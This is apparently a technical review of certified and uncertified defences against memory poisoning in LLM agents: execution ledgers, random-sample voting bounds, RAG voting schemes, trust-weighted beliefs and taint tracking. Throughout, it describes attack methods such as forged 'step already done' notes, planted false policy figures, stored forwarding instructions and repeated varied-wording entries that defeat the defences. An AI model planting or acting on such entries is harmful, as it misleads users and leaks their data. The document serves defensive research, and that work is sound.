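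Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works in a sum of this kind, since any weight that can resist an attacker will also exclude all untrusted entries. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The experiments covered only two settings, and at the higher weight, poison still made up 8.8% of what the agent read in the first test set. A setting in between, such as w_t = 0.24 and w_s = 0.51, would have a margin of 0.33, just enough to beat this attack. An attacker who tuned the wording could probably exceed that margin, but Karunanidhi's attacker did not try to. Karunanidhi proposes instead to cap the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources, but has not yet built this defence.

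Ranking by provenance has no certificate. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's answers mostly arrive through trusted channels. The first assumption fails for the backup note if the software labels the note internal because the agent wrote it.

### Trusting only a record of what the agent did

A claim in memory that a safety step has been completed can be checked against more reliable evidence. Agents often have to complete such steps before they act, for example by validating a source before adding to a patient's medical record. In a forged-reasoning attack, the attacker plants a note implying that the step is done, such as "Source X01 has been processed previously." The agent reads the note as its own history and skips the step.

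In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) assume that the attacker controls a component with permission to write to memory, such as a hijacked plugin. The component's forged entries carry valid signatures, so checking signatures made almost no difference. With signature checking, reworded forgeries succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and 44% on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 100% and 44% without a defence.

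The defence leaves the agent's memory unchanged and keeps a separate ledger. Only the code that carries out the agent's actions can write to the ledger, and it adds an event each time a safety step runs. Each event names the action, the subject (such as source X01) and the event's place in the sequence. It also carries an HMAC tag computed over these details and the previous event's tag, so nobody without the key can insert or alter an event unnoticed. When the agent proposes to skip a step, the software checks the chain of tags and looks for an event with the same action and subject. If it finds none, it runs the step, whatever the memory contains.

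No reworded forgery succeeded in 300 trials on each of three models. Rahman and Kim offer no formal theorem, but the zero follows from the design, as Sharma's does, because a guarded step can't be skipped without a matching event. An agent that always repeated the step would also score zero, but it would allow no legitimate skips, while the ledger allowed nearly all of them. The match on subject is also necessary, because a simpler version that only checked whether the step had ever run let an attacker use the validation of one source to skip validating another.

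A matching event proves that the step ran for that subject. As Rahman and Kim describe it, the event has no field for the result, so a validation that failed would justify skipping the step later, just as one that passed would. Events also never expire, even though a source that was sound in January may have changed by June. Rahman and Kim acknowledge this second problem and recommend an expiry date or a repeat check. They assume that the key stays inside the trusted code, that the attacker can't trigger the genuine action, and that developers have put a guard on every important decision.

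Most of what an agent remembers doesn't correspond to an action that a ledger could record. No event can show that the approval limit is $50,000 or that backups belong at a certain address. The ledger would help with the backup note only if the developers had required the agent to confirm the address with the user before any upload. A planted claim that the user had already confirmed it would then fail because the ledger would have no record of the confirmation, and the agent would have to ask.

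## How does voting over random samples of memory limit an attacker?

Filters and signatures assess whether a particular entry deserves trust, but neither can catch a dishonest employee's fluent, correctly signed lie about the approval limit. Sharma's second component has the agent answer the question several times, each time from a different random handful of entries, and uses a vote to choose the answer the user gets, without trying to identify the lie. If only one entry in twenty is false, most handfuls won't contain it, and the false answer should usually lose.

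### From pixels to documents

Sharma traces the method to work on image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool by changing an image slightly. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, the defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image hardly alters the mix of noisy copies, so if one label wins by a wide margin, no change below a certain size can overturn it.

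Levine and Feizi's randomised ablation shows an image classifier a new random selection of pixels in each round, so an attacker who has altered a few pixels affects only the rounds in which those pixels are visible. Zeng and colleagues applied the same method to the words of a text, and Sharma applies it to memory entries.

Before that, researchers had applied voting to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model reads each document separately. Suppose RobustRAG has a multiple-choice question and ten web pages, one of which an attacker controls. The model picks an option for each page, and the nine honest pages give six votes to option A, two to B and one to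 C. A leads B by four votes and the bad page can add only one, so A is guaranteed to win whatever the bad page contains, with no probability involved.

Most questions have no fixed list of options. For these, one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts a keyword at most once per answer, and has the model answer again using only the keywords whose counts reach a threshold. One bad page can add at most one to any count, so an attacker can only affect whether the few keywords near the threshold are kept. Xiang and colleagues try every combination of these keywords that the attacker could bring about and record the worst resulting answer.

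One test used Mistral-7B to answer 100 short-answer questions, with one bad page in ten. For 38 of the questions, the answer would provably stay correct under any attack. Accuracy without an attack was 71%. The calculation requires the correct answer and the honest pages, so researchers can use it to rate the defence on a test set, but users can't use it to check whether a new answer is safe.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of counting keywords. The model again answers from each document separately. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

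The theorem assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker's error rates are below stated limits. Under these assumptions, the chance of a bad document getting into the chosen set falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors on different pairs are independent. This is doubtful when there is an attacker, because a document worded to fool the checker when compared with one honest document may well fool it when compared with most of the others.

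Finding the largest consistent set takes too long with hundreds of documents, so Shen and colleagues also prove a sampling version. The software draws small groups of documents at random, favouring the more reliable ones, and the model answers from each group. If bad documents carry 10% of the total weight and each group has two documents, a group is clean with probability 0.9², or 0.81. With 20 groups, they prove that the chance of fewer than half being clean is at most 2.1%. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which is convenient but loose, and the exact chance is about 0.04%. Sharma's later proof is nearly the same but uses the exact calculation instead of the inequality.

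*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also forms small groups of documents, but compares the groups before the model answers. It turns each group into an embedding and picks the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the embeddings. For this to work, the clean groups must outnumber the rest. If two of ten documents are poisoned, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which is enough, but only 56 of the 120 possible triples are clean, which is too few.

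The resulting certificate limits how far poisoned documents can move the chosen embedding, but not what the model then outputs. The sentences "the approval limit is $10,000" and "the approval limit is $50,000" have very similar embeddings, so the false one could lie well within the permitted distance. In a test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the method had 71% accuracy and an attack success rate of 1%, but these are measured results that the theorem does not imply.

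### Any change, or one particular lie

These guarantees exclude different harms. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two properties that help distinguish them. An output is stable if the attacker can't change it at all, and valid if the attacker can't turn it into one of a set of harmful outputs. Stability matters in a chemical procedure, where 2.3 grams must not become 2.2. Validity is enough for advice on cleaning a kitchen counter, where the first word can change from "You" to "To" as long as the advice never becomes "mix bleach with ammonia".

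Ghitu and Wicker study poisoned training data, not memory. They split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Suppose five models vote for answer A, four for B and none for a harmful answer C. An attacker who corrupts one model can switch its vote from A to B and change the winner. To make C win, the attacker has to corrupt at least four models, for instance two that voted for A and two that voted for B, which leaves three votes for A, two for B and four for C. It is therefore often much easier to guarantee that the output isn't harmful (validity) than that it doesn't change (stability).

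RobustRAG's multiple-choice vote guarantees stability. Sharma's certificate guarantees validity by bounding the chance that the agent asserts a false claim the attacker chose beforehand, so an attack that only turns a correct answer into "I don't know" doesn't count as a success.

### Why web search is the easier case

Xiang and colleagues assume that few of the retrieved pages are bad. This has a basis in web search, where an attacker has to get past the search engine's ranking and is unlikely to compromise all of the top results. An agent's memory lacks that protection. Sharma points out that the attacker writes through the same path as legitimate users, while the agent is running, and can come back to write more. The number of bad entries retrieved then depends on how persistent the attacker is.

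A fact in an agent's memory also often has fewer true entries to support it than a fact on the web has pages. Many independent websites name the highest mountain, so one false page is outvoted. A company's approval limit may appear in only one or two memory entries, and a user's food allergy in just one. Xiang and colleagues note that a defence can recover the right answer from documents only if the useful honest ones outnumber the malicious ones. That condition fails when memory holds one true entry and one false one.

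Sharma's theorem starts from a fixed number of bad entries, even though Sharma presents the RAG defences as structurally incompatible with a live memory because they take the number of bad documents as known in advance. Random sampling changes how the guarantee weakens as the number of bad entries rises, but the guarantee still depends on assuming that number.

### The bound, step by step

When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the m most relevant entries with valid tags. These are the candidate pool. At most t of them are bad. The software then does the following n times:

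1. It draws k entries from the pool at random, without repeats.
2. The model answers the question from those k entries.
3. A language model acting as judge labels the answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither".

The label with the most votes wins, and the user gets the first answer that carries it.

The proof needs the probability that one sample contains no bad entries. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(m, k) possible samples, of which C(m − t, k) avoid every bad entry, so

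p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k).

With m = 20, k = 5 and t = 1, that probability is 11,628 / 15,504, or 0.75. Each sample contains a quarter of the pool, so it misses a given entry three quarters of the time.

The samples are independent draws from the same pool, so the number of contaminated ones follows a binomial distribution. With five samples, the probabilities are:

| Contaminated samples out of 5 | Probability |
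|---|---|
| 0 | 23.7% |
| 1 | 39.6% |
| 2 | 26.4% |
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% |

The proof counts every contaminated sample as a malicious answer. A malicious majority then needs at least three contaminated samples out of five, which has probability 0.104. In general, the bound is

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = ⌈n/2⌉ to n.

Once the attacker's entry is in the pool, making it more relevant doesn't help the attacker. In ordinary retrieval, an entry tuned to match the question goes to the top of the list and reaches the model almost every time. With random sampling, the top entry has the same one-in-four chance of being drawn as the twentieth. Sharma checked this with 300,000 simulated draws, and the share of contaminated samples matched the formula to within 0.0006.

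The proof also assumes that a clean sample never produces the malicious answer. This is reasonable when that answer is a specific false figure about a company's internal rules, but less so when it is a claim the model might guess.

Voting protects the agent's final answer but not against actions taken during the individual runs. If each run could send email, a run that read the stored instruction to forward tax messages would forward them before the votes were counted. At least one of the five samples contains the bad entry 76% of the time. A developer who used this defence for an agent with tools would have to keep the tools switched off until the vote was over.

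### What happened in the tests

Sharma tested the defence on 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, Nexora Corp, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agent and judge. The attacker was a legitimate user, so the planted entries had valid tags. The table gives the results with five samples of five entries.

| Honest entries in the store | How the false entry got in | Trials | Attack success rate | Bound |
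|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Planted directly | 450 | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| 10 | Planted directly | 450 | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| 10 | Planted as a paraphrase | 450 | 43.1% | 41.5% |
| 20 | Written by the agent during an attacker's conversation | 150 | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The two store sizes give very different levels of protection. The software was set to retrieve 20 candidates, but a store with ten honest entries and one false one can supply only 11. A random sample of five from those 11 includes the false entry 45% of the time. A new assistant with little in its memory therefore has the weakest guarantee, whatever its retrieval setting.

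Sharma describes the 8.0% as comfortably below the bound, which is a little generous because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.8% to 10.9%. The result is still what one would expect if the code does what the proof describes. The rate was also exactly 8.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Both models are from Anthropic's Claude family, so this does not support Sharma's claim that the defence works across model families. The bound gives a better reason to expect similar results with other models, because it already assumes that the false entry misleads the model every time.

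The last row is the most realistic test, because the agent itself saved the false claim. The vote cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% of trials to 5.3%. In three of the 15 scenarios, including one about a list of approved vendors, the agent rejected the claim as implausible even without the vote.

### The uncertified rival

In Sharma's tests with the same store of 20 honest entries, the uncertified defence A-MemGuard let through 3.8% of attacks and was probably better than the certified defence. A-MemGuard let through about 17 attacks in 450 trials, and the certified defence let through about 36 in 450. If the trials were independent and the defences equally effective, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Sharma calls the two defences comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals don't show that two rates are equal.

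It also differed slightly from the defence described in *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In the original, the agent retrieves several related memories and works out separately what each one implies for the current request. The software reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the others. It stores the rejected chains as "lessons" and checks later plans against them. This is meant to catch entries that look harmless alone, such as "Always prioritise urgent-looking emails", which is sensible advice in general but bad advice when the agent is handling a phishing message.

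Sharma's version compares only two answers, one that uses the retrieved memory and one that uses no memory. If they disagree, the agent gives the answer without memory. This works well against lies about Nexora Corp, because the model knows nothing about the company and the two answers always differ. But the model doesn't know the company's true policies either, so the same check would also reject true memories, and an agent can easily achieve a low attack success rate by ignoring its memory.

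Results for the original method vary widely. On an agent that handles medical records, Wei and colleagues cut end-to-end attack success from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval system. On a question-answering task, one configuration reduced attack success only from 48% to 43%. The "over 95%" cut in their abstract matches the retrieval-stage figures, which fell from 100% to about 2%, not the end-to-end figures.

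Wei and colleagues assume, as Sharma does, that only a small fraction of the memories are malicious, but they don't quantify that fraction. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, found that A-MemGuard gave little or no protection once forged entries had become the consensus. Sharma's certificate would also be worthless at that point, but an operator could estimate that point in advance.

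### Count meanings, not strings

The simplest way to vote among written answers is to return the exact text that occurs most often. Suppose two of the five samples contain the false entry, and both produce "The limit is $50,000". The three clean samples produce "I don't have that information", "I'm not sure what the limit is" and "Please check with finance". The false answer wins with two votes, since each clean answer gets only one, even though most of the samples were clean. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. It arises because a specific lie tends to be worded the same way each time, while honest uncertainty can be worded in many ways.

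Exact matching therefore reduces what the attacker needs from three contaminated samples to two. In the pool of 11, at least two of five samples are contaminated 75% of the time, compared with 41.5% for three. (Sharma's proof says that one contaminated sample would be enough, but a single malicious answer only ties with the other unique ones.)

Sharma counted the same set of answers both ways, using one run of each of the 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 93.3% of them when the program counted exact strings and in 13.3% when it counted the judge's labels. The second figure was low by chance, as the rate over 450 trials was 37.8%. Sharma didn't repeat the exact-string test at that scale, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, though there is little doubt that counting labels helped. Xiang and colleagues had seen the same problem with honest answers, since "Mount Everest" and "The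 highest mountain is named Everest" don't match as text, so RobustRAG counts keywords.

### Winning without a majority

Sharma's proof bounds the chance that more than half of the answers are malicious. But the algorithm picks the most common of three labels, which may not have a majority. With seven samples, three answers might be malicious, two correct and two neither. The malicious label then wins with three votes, but the bound covers only cases where it gets at least four.

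Sharma states a bound of 7.1% for seven samples and one bad entry among 20, which is the probability that at least four samples are contaminated. The probability that at least three are contaminated is 24.4%, and because the proof doesn't cover how the clean answers divide, this is the tightest bound it supports for the algorithm as written. The actual rate should be lower, because three contaminated samples would win only if the four clean answers split evenly or a tie went the attacker's way.

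With five samples, as in all the tests, the malicious label can't win outright with two votes, but it can tie 2–2–1, and the algorithm doesn't specify how to break ties. If ties always went to the attacker, two contaminated samples could be enough, and the bound for the pool of 20 would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%. If ties always went against the malicious label, the bound would stay at 10.4%, but Sharma's suggestion of moving from five samples to seven would then weaken the provable guarantee instead of tightening it.

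The results may show a trace of this. Sharma ran the paraphrase attack on the small store with one, two and three planted entries, and each time the measured rate was between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points above the bound. Sharma attributes these excesses to chance, and each is small enough on its own to be chance. Ties that went to the attacker or occasional errors by the judge would also produce a small excess.

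A simple repair is for the system to return an answer only if its label has more than half of the votes, and otherwise abstain. Sharma's proof then applies unchanged. Alternatively, one could keep the most-common-label rule and calculate what it would take for the malicious label to overtake both of the others, as Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm does for poisoned training data.

### What would the judge have to know?

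The judge is a more serious problem. It has to label "The limit is $50,000" as correct or malicious. In Sharma's tests, each scenario came with the right answer and the attacker's answer, so the judge had something to compare against. An assistant in a real company has no such list. If the judge could look up the true limit in the finance department's records, the agent could too, and it wouldn't need to rely on memory for the limit.

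A judge that could reliably identify malicious answers would make the vote unnecessary. The software could discard every answer labelled "malicious" and return one of the others, and no attack would succeed unless the judge made a mistake. The published algorithm instead returns a malicious answer whenever that label wins the vote, even though the judge has correctly identified it. This is a reasonable way to measure how often sampling alone would fail, but not a sensible design for a working system.

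Sharma checked the judge's reliability by comparing the labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to 84 answers. They agreed 97.6% of the time. This shows that the two models apply the labels consistently, but not that either could apply them without knowing the answers. The same model also labelled the answers for the vote and scored the final result, so a malicious answer that it misread would not have been counted as malicious in either.

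In a deployed system, a judge could more realistically decide whether two answers mean the same thing. It would group "The limit is $50,000" with "Purchases up to $50,000 need no approval" and put "The limit is $10,000" in a separate group, without knowing which is true. The vote would then be useful, because the number of samples behind each answer would be the system's only evidence.

Grouping answers by meaning allows more than three possible winners, so the vote is more likely to split. If the clean answers are "$10,000", "I don't know" and "it depends on the department", the false limit wins with two votes. The rule that a winner needs more than half of the votes is therefore essential. With it, the 10.4% bound holds if the judge groups the answers correctly. But the judge reads text that the attacker may have influenced, and Sharma acknowledges that a skilled attacker might write text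 to mislead the judge as well as the agent.

The vote can also outvote true memories, because sampling treats every entry alike. A true fact recorded in only one of 20 entries reaches three or more of the five samples just 10.4% of the time, the same as a single false entry. If the other samples give the model no clue, then about nine times in ten the agent will say that it doesn't know, even when nobody has attacked it. Larger samples would raise the chance of a majority equally for a true entry and a false one. Three separate honest entries that state the same fact would raise that chance to 68%.

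In Sharma's tests on ordinary questions, accuracy fell only from 90% to 85%. In a store of ten entries, a fact held in a single entry would win a majority half of the time, so most of the answers probably had support from more than one entry or from the model's general knowledge. A company's policies may well have such support, but an agent protected this way would usually fail to recall a food allergy that the user mentioned only once.

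## Does a bound on a few bad entries survive an attacker who keeps writing?

Sharma's 10.4% bound applies when one of the 20 candidate entries is false. But the dishonest employee who planted the $50,000 approval limit can plant it again tomorrow in different words. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send as many queries as the service's rate limits allow. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) raises the same problem for training data. Wang and Feizi point out that one person can pose as many users, so a guarantee that depends on counting bad items may soon be worthless.

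### The second false entry

With a pool of 20 entries, samples of five and five runs, the bound rises from 10.4% with one false entry to 40.2% with two, 68.4% with three and 94.7% with five. Once there are sixteen false entries, only four honest ones remain, so every sample contains a false entry and the bound is 100%.

The bound rises this fast because a sample is clean only if it misses every false entry. Three quarters of samples are clean when there is one false entry, but only 40% are when there are three. With most samples contaminated, the vote starts to favour the attacker and extra runs stop helping. Going from five runs to seven lowers the bound for one false entry but raises it for three, from 68% to 71%.

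The measured rates rose just as steeply. In Sharma's small store of ten honest entries, two false entries succeeded in 80.0% of trials and three in 92.7%, each slightly below its bound. Sharma did not test more than one false entry in the larger store.

The remedy is a larger pool. Sharma's rule of thumb of about 19 candidates for each false entry keeps the bound below 10%. The paper also says that with five or more false entries the bound stays near 1 whatever the pool size, but its own formula gives 9.5% for five false entries in a pool of 95, and a pool of 93 is enough to bring it below 10%.

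The practical difficulty is finding about 90 honest entries for the pool. Few companies' assistants will have that many about the approval limit, so the software would have to add entries about other things. These would dilute the true entries about the limit as much as the false ones.

Smaller samples also help. If each run read only one entry, five false entries in a pool of 20 would contaminate a quarter of the samples, and the bound would again be 10.4%. But the model could then never combine two memories in one answer. This trade-off may be unavoidable. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that, for training sets, if the best possible method needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n bad ones in a set of N. They proved this for several simple problems. An agent's memory isn't a training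 set, but the sampling bound behaves similarly.

The bound depends on how many false entries reach the pool, and an attacker's entries can make up a much larger share of the pool than of the store. Sharma cites the MemoryGraft attack, in which 10 poisoned entries in a store of 110 made up 48% of what the agent retrieved. At that share, a pool of 20 would have about ten false entries, and the bound would be nearly 100%.

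Honest entries can also crowd out false ones. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried to make an agent that handles medical records confuse two patients. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six honest entries, two of them about the same patient. Doubling the number of malicious prompts from two to four made no significant difference. The researchers attributed this to the retrieval method, which compared spelling and so favoured entries that mentioned only the first patient's number. An attacker who knew this could have reworded the malicious entries, so the result is weak evidence about persistent attackers in general.

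### The twentieth question

The 10.4% is also the risk for a single question, so the total risk grows with each question asked while the false entry stays in the store. Over 20 questions, with new independent samples each time, the chance of at least one false answer would be about 89% at a risk of 10.4% per question, or 81% at the 8.0% that Sharma measured. To keep the total risk over 20 questions below 10%, the pool would need about 60 entries, even with only one false entry.

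The risk might also grow from one question to the next. The agent in Sharma's model writes new entries after each interaction. If it gives the false answer once and saves it, the next pool may contain two false entries, and the bound rises to 40.2% without further work by the attacker. The agent also saves its correct answers, which counteracts this effect, so the first few answers could matter a great deal. Sharma did not measure this effect.

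Suppose the software instead drew the samples once and reused them whenever somebody asked the same question of the same pool. It would then give the false answer either every time, with probability 10.4%, or never. The chance of at least one false answer in 20 would fall from 89% to 10.4%, but the expected number would still be about two. This would help when one false answer does all the damage, as with a payment. But an attacker who could ask the question would see whether the answer was false. If it wasn't, they could add a harmless entry to change the pool and force a new draw.

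Separate groups remove the risk completely while the attacker has only one or two entries in the pool. The software divides the 20 candidates into five groups of four, and an answer must win in three groups. Two false entries can affect at most two groups, so they never win, however many questions users ask. RobustRAG isolates documents for the same reason. Sharma objects that a persistent attacker can plant an entry in every group, and the guarantee does fail abruptly at three false entries. If the software forms the groups at random, those three land in different groups 56% of the time. However, random samples are little better against three false entries, with a bound of 68%, or 52% if each sample has four entries.

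Deleting the false entry reduces the risk, but somebody has to notice it first. If they removed it after five questions, the chance of at least one false answer would be 42% instead of 89%.

Other guarantees replace the count of bad entries with a budget that lasts:

- **Identities.** Jiang and colleagues limit the number of identities an attacker ever controls. In their shared memory, users can rely on an entry without checking it themselves once enough different identities have endorsed it, and each identity can endorse an entry only once. An attacker with fewer identities than the threshold needs honest users to approve the entry by mistake. Posting it again doesn't add endorsements, though many different false entries would give honest users more chances to make a mistake.
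- **Time.** Wang and Feizi limit how long the attack lasts. They train a separate model on each period's data and let the most recent models vote. If each model uses one month of data, an attacker who is active for two months can corrupt at most two votes, however much they write. An agent could group its memories by month in the same way, provided attackers couldn't backdate entries. Sharma's tags cover the time of writing, so they would help with that.
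- **Rate.** Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, assume a fixed probability that each new data point is bad. They bound the average harm over an unlimited period, even if the attacker sees everything the system has learned so far. They have worked out the bound for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, both of which are far simpler than an agent answering questions from text.

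### One lie and one correction

Suppose a user tells the assistant, "My account number has changed." Sampling treats this entry the same way as a single false one, so in a pool of 20 it would usually lose the vote. With five separate groups, it would never win. Any rule that prevents a single entry from changing the answer, without distinguishing true entries from false ones, will block a correction as reliably as an attack.

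A correction also has to compete with the old information. If three entries contain the old account number, they reach a majority of the samples 68% of the time. Even in a sample that contains both numbers, the model may prefer the old one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes a test on 200 questions that each had two correct answers. One document supported the first answer, and between one and three supported the second. As the second answer gained documents, standard methods left out the first more often, although every document was accurate.

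*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes this kind of problem in image classifiers. It shows that classifiers with certified resistance to small changes can also ignore small changes that turn one handwritten digit into another. Exploiting this reduced a classifier's true accuracy to the level of random guessing. For training data, Wang and colleagues proved that in the extreme case where the answer for one input reveals nothing about any other, an attacker needs to corrupt only about as many examples as there are for that input. Similarly, if a user mentioned a food allergy only once, a single false entry matches all the evidence for it.

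People normally expect memory to answer questions that depend on one entry, or on the newest one. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests chat assistants on long histories and includes questions where new personal information has to replace old. According to *SGMem* (2025), 156 of LongMemEval's 500 questions concern a single session and 78 test such updates. The benchmark's designers chose these proportions, so they don't show how often such questions come up in real use.

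Voting lowered accuracy by only five percentage points in Sharma's tests, but that was in the store with ten entries, where a lone true entry is much more likely to be sampled. The table gives the chance that at least three of five samples contain an entry stating a given claim, true or false.

| Entries stating the claim | Pool of 10 | Pool of 20 | Pool of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
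| 2 | 92.4% | 40.2% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 68.4% | 2.7% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 94.7% | 9.5% |

If each answer had been in two of the ten entries, the expected accuracy would be about 83% (92.4% of the original 90%). This is close to the reported 85%, so the reported figure may depend on that much repetition. Sharma ran 80 utility trials across four configurations, probably 20 for each, so the drop from 90% to 85% may be a single question. The figure is also imprecise, since 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between 64% and 95%.

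More seriously, the 85% accuracy comes from the ten-entry store, where one false entry succeeded 37.8% of the time. The 8.0% attack success rate comes from the 20-entry store, for which Sharma reports no utility figure. Two entries stating the same fact would get only 40% of the votes there, so accuracy could be much lower.

### Limiting what an attacker can write

Sharma argues that ordinary company controls, such as a quota on how much each user can write, keep the number of false entries small. But a daily quota only slows the attacker, because entries in Sharma's store never expire. A user who can add one entry a day about approval limits would push the bound for a pool of 20 from 10% to 68% in three days. The attacker may also have several accounts. If the false entry arrives by email, the victim's own agent writes it, so it counts against the victim's quota.

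A limit at retrieval would be tighter. In a shared store, the software could admit at most one entry per user to each pool, so the number of bad entries in a pool would depend on how many accounts the attacker controls, not on how much they write. The drawback is that the finance department would also get only one entry, even on its own policies.

Sharma also suggests rejecting new entries that are too similar to existing ones. This works against copies, but an attacker can vary the wording. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, generated groups of six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-identical copies and none of the varied groups. Comparing embeddings caught many of the varied groups, but only at thresholds that also flagged more legitimate passages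 on the same topic.

Duplicate detection can also undermine the vote it is meant to protect. Three honest entries that state the approval limit may look like duplicates. If the filter keeps only one, the chance that the true limit reaches a majority in a pool of 20 falls from 68% to 10.4%. The filter might also reject a correction as a duplicate of the old entry, since "the limit is $50,000" and "the limit is $10,000" differ by one figure. Similarly, if an attacker writes a false limit first, the filter might reject the true one as a duplicate.

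The third control is an audit log, which lets an operator find false entries and roll them back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of them and no reports of how well recovery worked or what resources it required. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, includes a tool that can remove everything from a source the operator distrusts, preview the changes, and restore the entries if the removal was a mistake.

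Finding the false entry is harder. *MemAudit* (2026) presents a method for tracing harmful behaviour back to the memories that caused it, but the method needs a log of what the agent retrieved and can start only after somebody has noticed the harm. Because poisoned entries reinforce one another, it also works less well when there are many of them, which is when the voting bound fails too.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that after an entry is deleted, its content can survive in summaries, search indexes and shared copies. If the agent has repeated a false entry in two later notes, deleting the original still leaves two false entries in the pool.

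### Giving less weight to untrusted channels

Voting treats all entries alike, but a system that records where each one came from can weigh them differently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory called Nous that stores beliefs as probabilities. For a software project, it might store a 95% probability that the current database is PostgreSQL and a 5% probability that it is MongoDB. Each new statement updates these probabilities according to its reliability r, a number between 0 and 1.

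Singh sets a statement's reliability, r, to the lower of its wording score and its channel's trust value. An early version used only the wording, and false statements like "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" scored 0.96 on average. Taking the lower score prevents confident wording from raising r above the channel's trust value.

With two possible databases, a statement from a channel rated r multiplies the odds of the database it names by r/(1 − r). The odds rise ninefold if r is 0.9, stay the same at 0.5, and fall to a quarter at 0.2. So repeating a lie on a channel rated 0.2 lowers the odds the system assigns to it.

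Singh simulated an attack on Nous in which four trusted statements supported the true value and the attacker added up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust rating of 0.2. The attack never succeeded in 400 trials at each number of false statements. A memory that followed the majority resisted three false statements but failed every time against ten, and one that kept the latest value failed after a single false statement. Nous also failed every time when Singh gave the attacker's channel the same trust rating as the others. Singh found that Nous resisted any number of false statements from channels rated up to 0.5, but failed when the rating was above about 0.55.

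The 0.5 limit holds only when there are two candidates. Singh's formula divides the remaining probability, 1 − r, among the alternatives, so with n candidates a statement makes the value it names more likely whenever r is above 1/n. Nous adds any new value it encounters to the list of candidates. On a channel rated 0.2, an attacker could first name four other databases, bringing the total to six. Each later mention of MongoDB would raise its odds over PostgreSQL by a quarter, and a few dozen mentions could change the belief. Singh didn't test this attack. A rule that statements from low-trust channels can never raise a value's odds would prevent it.

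Weighting entries by channel eases the problem with corrections, because a new account number typed by the user can outweigh 50 web pages. But true corrections from untrusted channels can still lose out. When Singh sent them through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% when there was a lot of conflicting noise. The method also doesn't protect against the dishonest employee, who uses the same channel as honest colleagues.

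The trust values must also be right, and Singh's simulation assumed they were. When the attacker passed the false statements through a tool the agent trusted, the statements took on the tool's high rating and the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed again when the simulation kept the statements' original low rating as they passed through the tool. Singh says the defence needs this tracking, but has not built it.

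## How can rules about origin keep untrusted memory from causing actions?

Singh's defence lacked a rating that stays with a statement as it passes through other tools. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s as information-flow control. Applied to agent memory, information-flow control gives a different kind of certificate from the voting bounds. The proof holds however many entries the attacker plants, and nobody has to work out which ones are true, but it covers only what the agent can do after reading them.

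### Labels that travel with data

In 1976, Dorothy Denning described programs in which every value carries a label and information may move only in the direction the labels' order allows. Kenneth Biba's 1977 rule for integrity, meaning trustworthiness, bars low-integrity data from influencing anything that requires high integrity.

The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted. When a program combines several values, the result is untrusted if any of them is, so a summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted one is untrusted. A language model's output could depend on anything in its context, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each output the label of the least trusted text the model has read, and acknowledges that this may be stricter than necessary.

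Das and colleagues apply the two labels to whole sessions. In their email assistant, the tools that read the inbox are sources of taint, and the tools that send, reply or forward are sinks. A monitor, which is ordinary program code outside the model, enforces four rules:

1. A session starts untainted. It becomes tainted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
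3. Every entry the agent writes permanently takes the session's label at that moment.
4. In a tainted session, the monitor blocks every call to a sink.

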